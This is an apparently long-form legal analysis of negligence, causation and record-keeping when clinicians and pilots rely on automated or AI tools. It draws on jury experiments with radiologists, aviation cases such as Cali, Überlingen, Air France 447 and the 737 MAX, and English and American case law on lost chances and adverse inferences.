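The cancer story concerns a choice of treatment, while Michael Bernstein, a radiology professor at Brown University, and his colleagues studied missed diagnoses. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their experiment, in which more than 1,300 people judged two radiologists sued by patients or their families. One had missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient. The other had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after the delay in treatment.

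The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the other four, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some of those versions also included the AI's error rates.

In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the plaintiff when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. The six-point drop may be chance, but the rise when the AI was right is too large to dismiss. The AI's correct answer made the radiologist look much more careless, even though her mistake was the same each time.

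Jurors can legitimately judge a clinician more harshly when the tool's flag was correct, because the flag gave her a reason to look again. As with dismissed alerts, though, the strength of that reason depends on how often such flags are right, so a defense lawyer should present evidence of the tool's false alarms on similar patients.

Some participants learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its negative results that are wrong. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleeding, this information reduced support for the plaintiff from half to a third. Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as magic, and that learning it makes errors makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. That doesn't fit this case well, because the radiologist had agreed with the AI. Perhaps a low error rate persuaded participants that the bleeding was unusually hard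 to see.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment on the same brain case, in which 282 participants read one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. She missed the bleeding in both. Nearly 75% of participants found that she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice.

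Jurors had some reason to give her credit for the second reading, because it was evidence of effort. But the experiment did not test whether reading twice prevents mistakes, and the radiologists in Pesapane's study were nearly as likely to follow wrong advice when they had read the image first. A hospital's double-reading rule could therefore affect jurors' judgments more than it reduces harm to patients.

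Fear of this sort of verdict can also harm patients. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients suffer anxiety and undergo further tests as a result. A radiologist who never rejected a flag would call back every healthy patient the software flagged.

### How far the results apply to real trials

The participants in these experiments read a short story online and answered alone. They did not watch experts disagree, hear a judge explain the law or discuss the case with other jurors. Any of these could change the result. An expert might explain that a doctor who rejected unusual advice was following standard care, and a juror who thinks of AI as magic might hear from another juror who uses it every day.

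The researchers could also exclude participants who had not paid attention or understood, but a court has no similar way to exclude jurors. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who finished their survey for failing comprehension checks, although the main results were similar with everyone included.

Each story also began with an injured patient, so the experiments can show how people judge a doctor only after harm has occurred. A doctor choosing a treatment must also consider how likely each option is to cause harm. If she has strong evidence that the AI is wrong, rejecting its advice may reduce her chance of being sued, even if a jury would judge that decision more harshly than following the advice.

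Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind, so jurors' attitudes can affect settlements too. Those attitudes have less influence in England, where judges almost always decide negligence claims without a jury. Judges may also overrate a correct alert in hindsight, but these experiments did not test judges.

### Whether predictable lapses excuse the user

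If even experienced professionals predictably follow plausible but wrong advice, a court could expect less of them. The argument for this is that negligence law requires reasonable care, and a standard that skilled people regularly fail to meet is close to strict liability. Holding a nurse or radiologist liable for an ordinary limit of human attention may also do little to make others more careful.

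An experiment by Liu and Wu at Sun Yat-sen University in China gives some support to this last point. Their paper, *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, analyzes the work of 96 physicians on ten written cases. The physicians made a diagnosis, saw ChatGPT's answer and could then change their minds. Those who read that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% of the final diagnoses right, compared with 59.2% for a control group. With only 24 physicians in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points, and reading a statement about responsibility on a screen is much less frightening than facing a lawsuit.

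But Liu and Wu found a possible danger in lowering the duty. Physicians who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got only 49.6% right, and their confidence was a much poorer guide to whether they were correct. The drop in accuracy fell just short of statistical significance. If the drop is real, telling users that someone else will share the blame could make them worse at catching errors.

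The most accurate group, with 71.7% right, received cues about responsibility when its members disagreed with the AI. That result favors requiring institutions to design their procedures around predictable lapses. A hospital that knows its radiologists will sometimes defer to a wrong answer can no longer call the resulting injuries unforeseeable. It is also better placed than an individual radiologist to change the display, add warnings, limit the number of scans per shift and measure whether errors fall.

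Under Hand's formula, this duty could be demanding. Suppose an AI gives plausible wrong advice on 400 of a hospital's scans each year, and radiologists follow it in 36% of cases, or 144. A better display that halved that number would prevent 72 errors a year and, if one error in 20 causes serious injury, three or four serious injuries. The hospital would need a very good reason not to pay for the display. Its actual rates may differ greatly from those in Pesapane's study, but it can measure them.

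Some patients would be worse off if courts excused the user without holding the institution to a duty of its own. If a court found Dee's lapse excusable, the hospital would not be vicariously liable for it. Mr. Park's family would then have to prove that the hospital itself had been careless, for example in its staffing or in dropping the old screen.

Courts should probably judge the user and the institution separately. The user's duty should cover what a person can reliably do, such as following the checking procedure, responding to visible warning signs and reporting failures. Limited attention is a weak excuse for a radiologist who skips a required first reading. A radiologist who followed every step and still accepted a plausible mistake by the system has a much stronger defense, and the court should then look closely at whether the hospital had tested those steps.

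The institution also has to preserve the skills its procedures depend on. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors' rate of finding precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. The study compared results before and after, so something else may have caused the decline. But a hospital that relies on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes should periodically check how well they perform without it.

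## Pilots, airlines and aircraft automation

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than nurses or radiologists have, and airliners record far more of what their crews do, so investigators can often reconstruct, second by second, what a system displayed and how the crew responded. In one situation, regulators have gone further than medicine has and required pilots to follow an automated system's instructions.

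### The pilot in command

Every flight has a pilot in command, who has the final say over it. US regulations make her directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and let her break other flight rules as far as an emergency requires. She can leave the flying to a copilot or an autopilot, but she remains responsible for the flight.

A pilot's responsibility does not make her liable for every accident. American courts decide aviation claims under "the ordinary rules of negligence and due care", according to *United States v. Schultetus* (1960), which Syfert quotes in an index of legal authorities. But her responsibility does affect what other people should foresee. In a First Circuit case, a small plane flew into high ground in Puerto Rico in January 2002, killing the pilot and four members of his family. Relatives sued over the air traffic controller's conduct. The trial judge found that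 the controller could not reasonably have foreseen the pilot's actions, because they directly violated a pilot's duties. HeartWise benefited from a similar division of labor when its license left decisions about patients to the clinic.

In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), a federal judge in Ohio called keeping a proper lookout an "unavoidable" duty for anyone in charge of a plane under automatic control. In July 1947 an army fighter crossing Ohio at 220 miles per hour "under robot control" struck a small private plane, killing the two people in it. The army pilot testified that he had looked in every direction every 15 seconds and had never seen the other plane. He did not know he had hit it until he returned to base. The judge found that he had failed to keep a proper lookout, a duty that was especially clear because the fighter was crossing an established airway.

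Nobody suggested that the automatic pilot had malfunctioned. It kept the fighter flying but could not detect other aircraft, so the pilot had no basis for relying on it to avoid them. Even by his own account, the fighter traveled nine-tenths of a mile between his looks outside. Automation also weakened his excuse, because a pilot who does not have to hold the controls has more time to look outside.

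### Cali: the wrong waypoint

By the 1990s, cockpit computers could both hold a course and navigate. On the night of December 20, 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 was approaching Cali, Colombia, whose airport lies in a long mountain valley. The flight was running late, and the controller offered a more direct approach. The crew accepted it, although the copilot said they would have to "scramble to get down".

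Two court opinions describe what happened next: *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995* (1997), by a federal trial judge in Florida, and the Eleventh Circuit's *Piamba Cortes v. American Airlines Inc* (1999). One of the pilots wanted to fly to Rozo, a radio beacon near the airport. The charts gave Rozo's code as R, so he typed R into the flight management computer, which listed twelve beacons. The first was Romeo, 132 miles to the northeast, and he selected it without checking. The plane turned left toward the mountains.

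About a minute and a half later the pilots began to turn back to the right, but they kept descending. An alarm warned of high ground seconds before the plane hit a mountain, less than four minutes after the wrong entry. The crash killed 159 people.

The airline argued that choosing the first beacon was understandable because the computer listed the nearest ones first. But the airline's own training required the pilots to discuss a new waypoint before activating it. They could also have compared the coordinates on the screen with those on the chart, which would have exposed the mistake. Like looking up a citation in a legal database, this check was quick and independent of the system that produced the error.

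### What the pilots knew

An international treaty, the Warsaw Convention, limited the airline's liability to $75,000 per passenger unless the passengers' families proved "willful misconduct", a higher standard than ordinary negligence. In 1997 the trial judge, Stanley Marcus, ruled that they had proved it and that no reasonable jury could disagree.

Marcus called the failure to verify the waypoint "concededly negligent and at least arguably reckless", but he based his decision on the continued descent. The airline had told its pilots in training not to descend in Latin America unless they knew exactly where they were, and this crew had plenty of warning signs that they were off course. The cockpit had seven compasses, and the plane's heading swung from 193 degrees to 100 degrees in 100 seconds. The crew reported being 38 miles from the Cali beacon, and more than a minute later they were still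 38 miles away. At over 250 knots, a plane on the right course would have come about five miles closer.

Selecting Romeo was a momentary slip, but the pilots continued descending for several minutes as evidence against the computer's route accumulated. They could have safely stopped descending until they knew where they were, without working out what had gone wrong, though this would have delayed their landing. Dee had no equally simple way to make Mr. Park safe while she investigated, although she could have called a doctor.

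In 1999 the Eleventh Circuit set aside Marcus's ruling on willful misconduct. It read the treaty, as a later protocol had clarified it, to require proof that the crew acted recklessly and actually knew that harm would probably result, not just that they should have known. The court agreed that the pilots must have realized they were off course, but thought a jury could find that they did not realize how far.

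Another misleading instrument was part of the evidence for that view. The captain had tuned one of his radios to the wrong frequency, which made the Tulua beacon appear to be on the plane's left. When he corrected the frequency, the indicator moved, and he may have concluded that the plane had just crossed its proper route. He later told the copilot, "You're okay, you're in good shape now". The appeals court sent the question of willful misconduct back for a trial, without clearing the airline.

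An honest but careless belief in an instrument can therefore defeat a charge of willful misconduct but not a negligence claim, because the test for negligence is what a reasonable pilot would have realized. Marcus had also ruled for the families of the cabin crew, who sued for ordinary negligence under Florida law and did not have to overcome the treaty's limit. *Piamba Cortes* concerned a passenger and did not change that ruling.

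### Why the suppliers paid a share

American also blamed two suppliers. Jeppesen had produced both the charts, which used R for Rozo, and the navigation database, which used R for Romeo. Honeywell had made the computer that contained the database. Marcus rejected the argument that the suppliers' mistakes relieved the airline of responsibility for what its pilots did afterward. Perhaps a supplier should have foreseen that a confusing code would mislead a crew, but that was a reason to hold the supplier liable as well as the airline.

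American then sought a contribution from both companies toward the $300 million that it and its insurers had paid to victims and families. Another judge of the same court let these claims go forward in *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20* (1998). CBS News' *Jury: Crash Mostly Airline's Fault* reports that after a nine-week trial the jury found American 75% responsible, Jeppesen 17% and Honeywell 8%. The jury decided that the suppliers had produced a defective product. If those shares applied to the whole $300 million, American would bear $225 million, Jeppesen $51 million and Honeywell $24 million, but according to FlightGlobal the court still had to hold hearings on the amounts.

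This resembles the problem in *Lowe*, where one screen showed the surgeon a start time that the software had changed. In both cases, a user skipped a check that would have revealed the error, and a maker had supplied two conflicting pieces of information. American alleged that its suppliers had known about the defect for years without correcting or announcing it. A maker that knows of such a defect can remove it for every user at once; otherwise, each crew has to notice it separately, often with little time.

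### Überlingen: a machine and a controller disagree

The crew at Cali trusted a computer too much, while one of the crews in the collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, trusted a machine too little, although that crew's manuals gave it some reason for distrust.

Traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) units on nearby aircraft exchange signals. When two aircraft are about to come dangerously close, the units coordinate so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet in airspace controlled by Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company. A single controller was covering two workstations. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend.

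Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian copilot pointed out that the system called for a climb, but another pilot answered that the controller was sending them down. The Russian crew kept descending. The DHL crew followed its TCAS and also descended, and the planes collided, killing all 71 people aboard. The controller could not see what either system had advised.

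Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reported in 2004 that the Russian crew's decision was an immediate cause of the collision, along with the controller's late reaction. It also blamed international regulations and manufacturers' and airlines' instructions on TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. One passage in the Russian airline's manual described obeying the controller as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, while another prohibited maneuvers against TCAS advice.

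Under *Bolam*, a court would have had trouble finding the Russian pilots negligent if responsible pilots with the same manuals might also have obeyed the controller. The people who wrote the rules had a weaker excuse, because the danger was already known. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed a controller. No pilot could remove that danger alone, because a pilot cannot control which instruction the other crew will obey.

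In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, decided that pilots must follow advice from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) immediately, even when it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not maneuver in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports that it is following TCAS, the controller must stop directing the aircraft's flight path until the conflict is over.

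After this change, a pilot who did what the Russian crew did would almost certainly be in breach, because ICAO had removed the reasonable doubt about which instruction to follow, even though the machine was no more accurate than before.

The courts focused on the organizations behind the accident. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three of those convicted were managers, who received suspended prison sentences. The BFU had found that managers had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while a colleague rested. The controller on duty during the accident never stood trial because a man whose family died in the crash killed him in 2004.

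Spanish courts also held Honeywell and another company, ACSS, liable to some of the victims' relatives for the collision avoidance equipment. A manufacturer can therefore be liable if defects in its product or instructions helped cause the harm, even when following the device's advice would have prevented the accident.

### Air France 447: when the automation stops

A crew may also have to take over from automation without warning. On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected. The pilots put the Airbus A330 into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift, and did not recover from it. All 228 people aboard died.

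The autopilot did not malfunction when it disconnected, because it had no reliable speed to act on. But the disconnection left the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude and at night, with instruments that gave conflicting readings. In its 2012 report, France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, also described how the stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low, because the computer treated the data as invalid. When the pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading rose and the warning returned. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning could have concluded that he was making things worse.

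In their criminal case against Air France and Airbus, French prosecutors had to prove that the companies themselves had been negligent and that this negligence had caused the crash, as The Nightly's *Court hears verdict in Air France and Airbus appeal case* explains. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies, finding negligence but no provable causal link, according to Airways. Prosecutors had asked that court to drop the charges but later appealed to allow "the full potential of the legal appeals procedure" to play out, as Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reports.

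The Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal on May 21, 2026 and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It called them "solely and entirely responsible" and the accident a "foretold catastrophe". Airways reports that the court convicted them because they had known about the risk of ice in the speed sensors and about inadequate pilot training, and had not dealt with these problems soon enough. The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum.

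The words "solely and entirely" make more sense as a judgment about whose fault the crew's mistakes were than as a finding that the crew made none. The BEA's investigators concluded that the pilots had caused the stall by mishandling the problem. If an airline and a manufacturer know that a sensor can fail and disconnect the autopilot, they should foresee that an untrained crew may respond badly. The crew's error is then part of the danger the companies should have prevented, so it does not excuse them.

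The two Paris courts disagreed mainly about causation, which is easier to establish for the sensors than for the training. Sensors that had not iced over would have prevented the emergency. Better training would have improved the crew's chance of handling it, but nobody can be certain that they would have recovered.

The conviction is not a ruling on civil negligence. A family suing an airline for damages can usually rely on its pilots' carelessness, for which the airline is liable as their employer, without showing any fault in its management, whereas the criminal case depended on the companies' own failings. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal, so the conviction may not be final. France's highest criminal court, the Cour de cassation, would not reconsider the facts, but could uphold the conviction or,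 if the appeal court had misapplied the law, annul it or order another trial.

### The 737 MAX: a machine that relied on its pilots

Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX depended on pilots to correct the automation. The plane had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS used one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

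When Boeing analysed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, it assumed that pilots would notice the movement, pull back on the controls and, if necessary, switch off the motor that MCAS was using. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed manufacturers to assume that a crew would react to such a problem within about four seconds. On that assumption, an unwanted activation in normal flight was a manageable failure, so it did not need the protection that regulators require against failures that can destroy an aircraft.

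A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on assuming that pilots will respond correctly. Regulators want failures that would cause a crash to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose a false reading triggers the software once in a million hours. No plane crashes if every crew responds correctly, but if one crew in ten does not, there is a crash every 10 million hours, a hundred times the acceptable rate. An engineer who checked only the sensor and the software would miss this difference, because it comes entirely from the pilots' responses.

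The assumption went unchecked partly because Boeing tested an easier problem than the one the crews faced. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the nose but not the sensor failure that could cause it. In the accidents, the failed sensor also set off speed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the controls. The pilots had to work out which of these problems mattered as the nose pitched down. Boeing's tests could not measure how long that would take because they left out the other alarms.

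Boeing also had evidence against the assumption. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not give this result to the FAA, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees and so depended on what the company told it. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and left it out of the pilots' manual, so crews could not prepare for a failure that Boeing, in its safety analysis, expected them to correct.

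A correct response was possible. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same plane, switched off the motor that adjusts the tail, and landed safely. But they had an extra pilot in the cockpit to help, and one success is weak evidence that ordinary crews will succeed reliably. The Ethiopian pilots also switched off the motor, but by then the plane was flying too fast for them to adjust the tail by hand.

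No civil jury has decided whether Boeing's assumption was negligent in the Ethiopian case, because the company accepted liability in 2021 and later trials have concerned only the amount of compensation. *Boeing Crash Victim's Estate Awarded $28 Million by Chicago Jury* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) describes the first verdict over that crash, and *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of 24-year-old who died* (Yamat, 2026) reports another. These awards reflect how jurors valued the families' losses, but they do not set a standard for safety analysis.

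If a court had to judge the assumption, the ten-second test would probably matter more than the official four-second guideline, because the test concerned this particular system and the guideline was general. A manufacturer that follows a regulator's guidance has good evidence of reasonable care, as does a doctor who follows NICE guidelines. But reasonable engineers who saw that the test and the guideline conflicted would have repeated the test with ordinary pilots and all the alarms, since a few more days in a simulator would have cost very little compared with the loss of an airliner.

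### When a rule can require obedience

ICAO requires pilots to follow collision-avoidance advice from TCAS unless doing so would endanger the plane. This is stricter than Berz's proposal for medicine, which lets a doctor reject a tool's advice for a good reason. The stricter rule can be justified in aviation partly because aviation has information that hospitals often lack.

Engineers have measured how well TCAS works. They can use radar recordings to simulate huge numbers of encounters and compare how often aircraft collide when crews follow its advice and when they do not, including cases in which TCAS makes things worse. A regulator that requires crews to obey TCAS accepts that a few people may die as a result, and it should know that more would die otherwise. Few hospitals could say that requiring doctors to follow a diagnostic tool would prevent more deaths than it caused, especially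 among atypical patients.

Airlines also train their crews to respond to TCAS in much the same way. Its advice is simple, usually to climb or descend at a certain rate, and pilots practice responding in simulators until they can begin within seconds. A rule requiring people to obey a machine is fair only if they know what obeying involves. The Air France 447 and 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when a design depends on a response that crews have not practiced.

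Flight recorder data can then be used to check whether the rule works. The Cali judges knew the plane's heading and altitude at each moment and could listen to the pilots' conversation. Investigators recovered the Air France recorders from the ocean floor two years after the crash. VitalSign's log might show that it sent no alert on Mr. Park's ward, but probably nothing would record how often Dee looked at him or what she saw.

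Recorded data are most useful when someone independent examines them. The BFU and the NTSB investigate to prevent accidents, not to assign legal blame, so they can criticize an airline, a manufacturer and a regulator in the same report. After Überlingen, this process led to changes in both the rules and TCAS. A later version of the system is better at reversing its advice when one crew flies the wrong way. A lawsuit between a patient and a hospital seldom leads to such changes, particularly if it settles.

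These conditions would support strong reliance on many machines, but two features of a midair encounter make obeying TCAS unusually valuable. First, the crew has perhaps half a minute and usually no better source of information. At night, a pilot may be unable to judge another plane's altitude by eye, and a controller's radar picture is several seconds old. Second, each crew's safety depends on what the other does. Suppose one crew in ten goes against TCAS. In 18% of encounters, exactly one of the two crews would do so, and both planes might then climb or both descend. A doctor who overrides a diagnostic tool may harm her patient, but she does not make it more dangerous for other doctors to follow the tool.

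Pilots must obey TCAS advice without first checking it, but they must verify a waypoint before they activate it. A crew can check a waypoint against a chart in seconds, and if the two disagree, it can stop descending while it finds out why. Checking TCAS advice would use up the time the crew has to avoid a collision.

Even the TCAS rule covers only advice that the system gives. A pilot cannot treat the absence of a warning as proof that no aircraft is nearby, because some small aircraft carry no equipment that TCAS can detect. When the weather allows, she still has to look out of the window, as the army pilot did in 1947. A hospital could similarly require nurses to call a doctor whenever VitalSign sends an alert, but not allow them to assume that a patient is well when it does not.

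## Records, causation and the division of fault

Suppose a court accepts that a reasonable nurse would have visited Mr. Park more often, even though VitalSign had sent no alert. His family could still lose, because they must also prove that the extra visits would more likely than not have saved him. This standard of proof is called the balance of probabilities.

The proof must show that a visit would have alerted Dee that he was getting worse, that she would have called a doctor, that the doctor would have treated him sooner, and that the earlier treatment would have kept him alive. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), a High Court case about a doctor who should have sent a man to hospital, the judge divided a similar inquiry into three questions: whether the man would have got worse in hospital before a certain hour, what treatment he would have received, and how far he would have recovered.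 None of these events had happened, so the court had to infer them from whatever records existed.

### Which records matter

The inputs show whether the tool received correct information. If someone entered Mr. Park's blood pressure wrongly, the missing alert may be that person's fault rather than that of VitalSign's maker. The software version and settings matter because the maker may have updated the tool since his death, and an expert who tests today's version may learn little about the one running that night.

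The output can be harder to preserve when the tool issued no alert. VitalSign calculates a score every 15 minutes. If Mr. Park's risk rose from 8% to 24% overnight, it stayed below the 25% alert threshold, so his family could find the rise only if VitalSign stored every score and not just alerts.

A court also needs to know what the user saw, which may differ from what the system stored. In *Lowe*, the surgeon's order screen showed a different start time from the stored one, so a log of the stored time alone would have made her look careless.

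Someone has to record why the user followed or overrode the output. Clyde & Co advises clinicians who consult a chatbot to write down why they used it, what prompt they gave it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. A nurse can't write a note like this for every 15 minutes that pass without an alert, but she can record when she looked at the patient and what she found.

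Good records let an expert rerun the tool under the original conditions. According to Deka Chambers, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's drafters expect experiments to sometimes fill gaps in the evidence. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) gives the example of reviewing the prompts and generating different scenarios to see how the AI reached its output. If a tool gives varying answers, an expert could run the same version on the same inputs 100 times. If it reports a tumor in 80 runs, a radiologist who carelessly failed to use it would probably have received a warning had they done so. Clyde & Co points out that without the inputs or the old version, it may be hard to show what proper use would have produced.

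Logs that could help establish causation or fault may be deleted before anyone sues. The EU will require automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, but an injured person in England usually has three years to sue. A hospital that deletes logs on schedule should make an exception when a patient dies unexpectedly.

### When missing records count against the defendant

Thomas Keefe spent more than 35 years as a ship's cook and blamed the Isle of Man Steam Packet Company for his hearing loss. Manx Radio's *Steam Packet loses compensation battle* reports that his widow, Carol, continued the claim after he died. The company had failed in its duty to measure the noise on its ships. The trial judge accepted that the noise was sometimes excessive, but dismissed the claim because Carol Keefe could not prove that her husband had regularly endured it for more than eight hours.

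In 2010 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet*. Lord Justice Longmore held that when a defendant's own breach makes proof difficult, a court should "judge a claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's evidence critically". No other plausible cause of the deafness had emerged, so the court awarded Mrs. Keefe £3,000 plus interest. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. The burden of proof stays with the claimant, but where evidence is missing, the court draws the conclusion that is less favourable to the party responsible for the gap.

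*Shawe-Lincoln* shows how far the principle extends. A 75-year-old man hurt his back when his lodger pushed him. Nine days later his family telephoned an out-of-hours doctor, who noted that his legs had gone numb and decided to wait. The doctor later admitted negligence. With proper care, the man would have been in hospital about 37 hours earlier. He argued that because of the delay there were no hospital records of his condition during those hours, and that the court should therefore treat his evidence as generously as Mrs. Keefe's.

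The judge distinguished *Keefe*. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 260* (2025) quotes him as saying that an inference depends on how closely the breach is connected with the missing evidence, what the other evidence shows, and what further evidence a party could have produced. The Steam Packet had failed to make the very measurements that Mrs. Keefe needed, whereas the doctor's duty was to get his patient examined and treated, and the hospital's notes would have been a by-product.

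The Court of Appeal was similarly cautious in *Johnstone v Fawcett's Garage* (2025), in which a man claimed that asbestos at a garage had caused his wife's fatal cancer. He wanted the judge to accept his expert's exposure figures because the garage had no air monitoring records. The court refused, partly because the garage would have had to keep such records for only five years, so they would have been gone two decades before the trial. It also held that missing records could not require a judge to accept calculations that contradicted the facts he had found.

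A court has less need to draw an inference when good substitute evidence exists. In *Mackenzie v Alcoa* (2019), another deafness claim, an engineer had estimated the noise from readings at a similar factory. Keoghs' *Lost in Time* explains that the Court of Appeal declined to extend *Keefe* to that case. If an expert successfully reruns an AI tool, a court could likewise have little reason to draw an inference.

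According to Deka Chambers, the taskforce's drafters suggest that *Keefe* could be used in AI cases against a developer that should have ensured its system recorded certain inputs, or against a professional who should have written down a decision about whether an output was reliable. Both uses are close to the original case because the breach is the failure to make the missing record. Mr. Park's family would still need some evidence of their own for the court to treat benevolently, such as a daughter's testimony that he was shivering and confused two hours before Dee called the doctor.

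### Why an error does not prove negligence

Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a court may infer negligence from the accident itself when the defendant controlled whatever caused the injury and such accidents do not ordinarily happen if people take care. The classic example is sacks of sugar falling from a warehouse onto a passer-by.

Berz gives several reasons why an algorithm's mistake will rarely qualify. Even validated systems produce false positives and false negatives, so an error can occur when everyone has taken care. Control is usually divided among the developer, the hospital and the clinician. And if nobody can see how the system reached its result, a claimant may lack the undisputed facts that the inference requires.

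A pattern of errors can be much stronger evidence. Suppose the maker's tests show that VitalSign misses 10% of sepsis cases, but the hospital's records show that the software missed 12 of the last 30. If the 10% rate still held, a result that bad would occur by chance only about once or twice in 100,000 sets of 30 cases. Something has probably gone wrong with the software, the settings or the choice of patients, and the hospital would have to explain why it had not noticed.

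### A check that works 40% of the time

Under the ordinary "but for" test, a breach causes an injury if the injury would not have happened without the breach. This test works badly when the missing precaution is an imperfect check. Suppose regular visits would have saved 40% of patients like Mr. Park. On those figures alone, he would probably have died anyway, so his family recovers nothing. If the visits would have saved 60%, the family recovers in full, with no deduction for the 40% chance that he would have died regardless.

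Over 100 similar deaths, with a loss of $1 million each, the results are as follows.

| Patients the check would have saved | Loss the carelessness caused | Damages on the ordinary test | Damages in proportion to the lost chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $40 million | $0 | $40 million |
| 60% | $60 million | $100 million | $60 million |

The ordinary test therefore gives hospitals too little reason to adopt precautions that usually fail. A display that halves the rate at which radiologists accept wrong advice could be well worth buying under Hand's formula. But a patient whose only evidence is that figure could show only an even chance that the display would have helped, and the law requires more than an even chance. A hospital that carelessly omitted the display could then owe those patients nothing.

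Claimants who cannot prove causation from one breach can sometimes do so by proving more than one. Suppose the hospital should have kept both the regular visits and the old sepsis screen, and each would independently have saved 40% of patients. Together they would have saved 64%, because 60% of 60%, or 36%, would have died despite both. Since the same hospital was responsible for both omissions, the family meets the more-likely-than-not test.

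Defendants can also lose because of how courts assess a chain of events. If there is a 60% chance that a visit would have revealed Mr. Park's sepsis and a 70% chance that treatment would then have worked, the chance that a visit would have saved him is only 42%. But judges often decide each step separately and treat it as settled once it is more likely than not, so the family would win even though the whole sequence was unlikely. A defense lawyer should ask the court to consider the steps together.

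### Damages for a lost chance

Some courts let a claimant recover for the lost chance itself. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld an award against a doctor who had failed to diagnose stomach cancer. The jury valued the full loss from the patient's death at $875,000 and found that the patient had a 37.5% chance of survival at the time of the negligence. It therefore awarded $328,125 for the lost chance. Many other American states accept such claims in medical cases, but some, including Texas, do not.

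English courts reject claims for the loss of a chance of recovery in medical cases. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a patient that a lump was harmless, and the delay reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords dismissed his claim by three votes to two, because he would probably not have been cured even with a prompt diagnosis.

Clients of careless lawyers do better under English law. If a solicitor relies on an AI tool that overlooks a filing deadline, and the client loses a lawsuit with a 40% chance of winning £1 million, a court can award about £400,000. Judges justify the difference partly on the grounds that they decide physical facts one way or the other, but assess the decisions of other people, such as opponents and judges, as chances. This distinction is hard to defend to Mr. Park's family, who also lost something valuable but uncertain.

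### Material contribution

English law relaxes the but-for test in some cases where several causes combine. Suppose a patient receives 6 mg too much of a drug because the maker's software, the hospital's settings and a nurse's entry each added 2 mg, and an excess of 4 mg was enough to kill him. Each defendant could truthfully say that the other 4 mg would have killed the patient anyway. A court can hold all three liable because each materially contributed to the death.

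Mishcon de Reya reports that the taskforce added this approach to its final statement and saw "no reason in principle" why it could not apply to AI. Lawyers summarize the test differently: Mills & Reeve describes a harm that would have happened in any event, while Deka Chambers says the harm must be one that would not have happened without the wrongdoers' combined actions. Both summaries fit the overdose if "in any event" means even without any one of the contributions. Deka Chambers also describes the approach as limited to cases with multiple wrongdoers, which is narrower than some earlier decisions.

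Of those decisions, *Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016) would help Mr. Park's family most. A hospital negligently delayed treating a man's appendicitis, and sepsis developed over several hours, injuring his heart and lungs. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Bermuda, held the hospital liable because the negligent delay had materially contributed to the sepsis. The appendicitis was nobody's fault, and the hospital was the only wrongdoer. Mr. Park's family could argue that his infection also grew worse with each hour that nobody treated it. But they would need medical evidence about those hours, because the Court of Appeal held in *Tahir v Haringey Health Authority* that showing that delay can cause harm in general is not enough.

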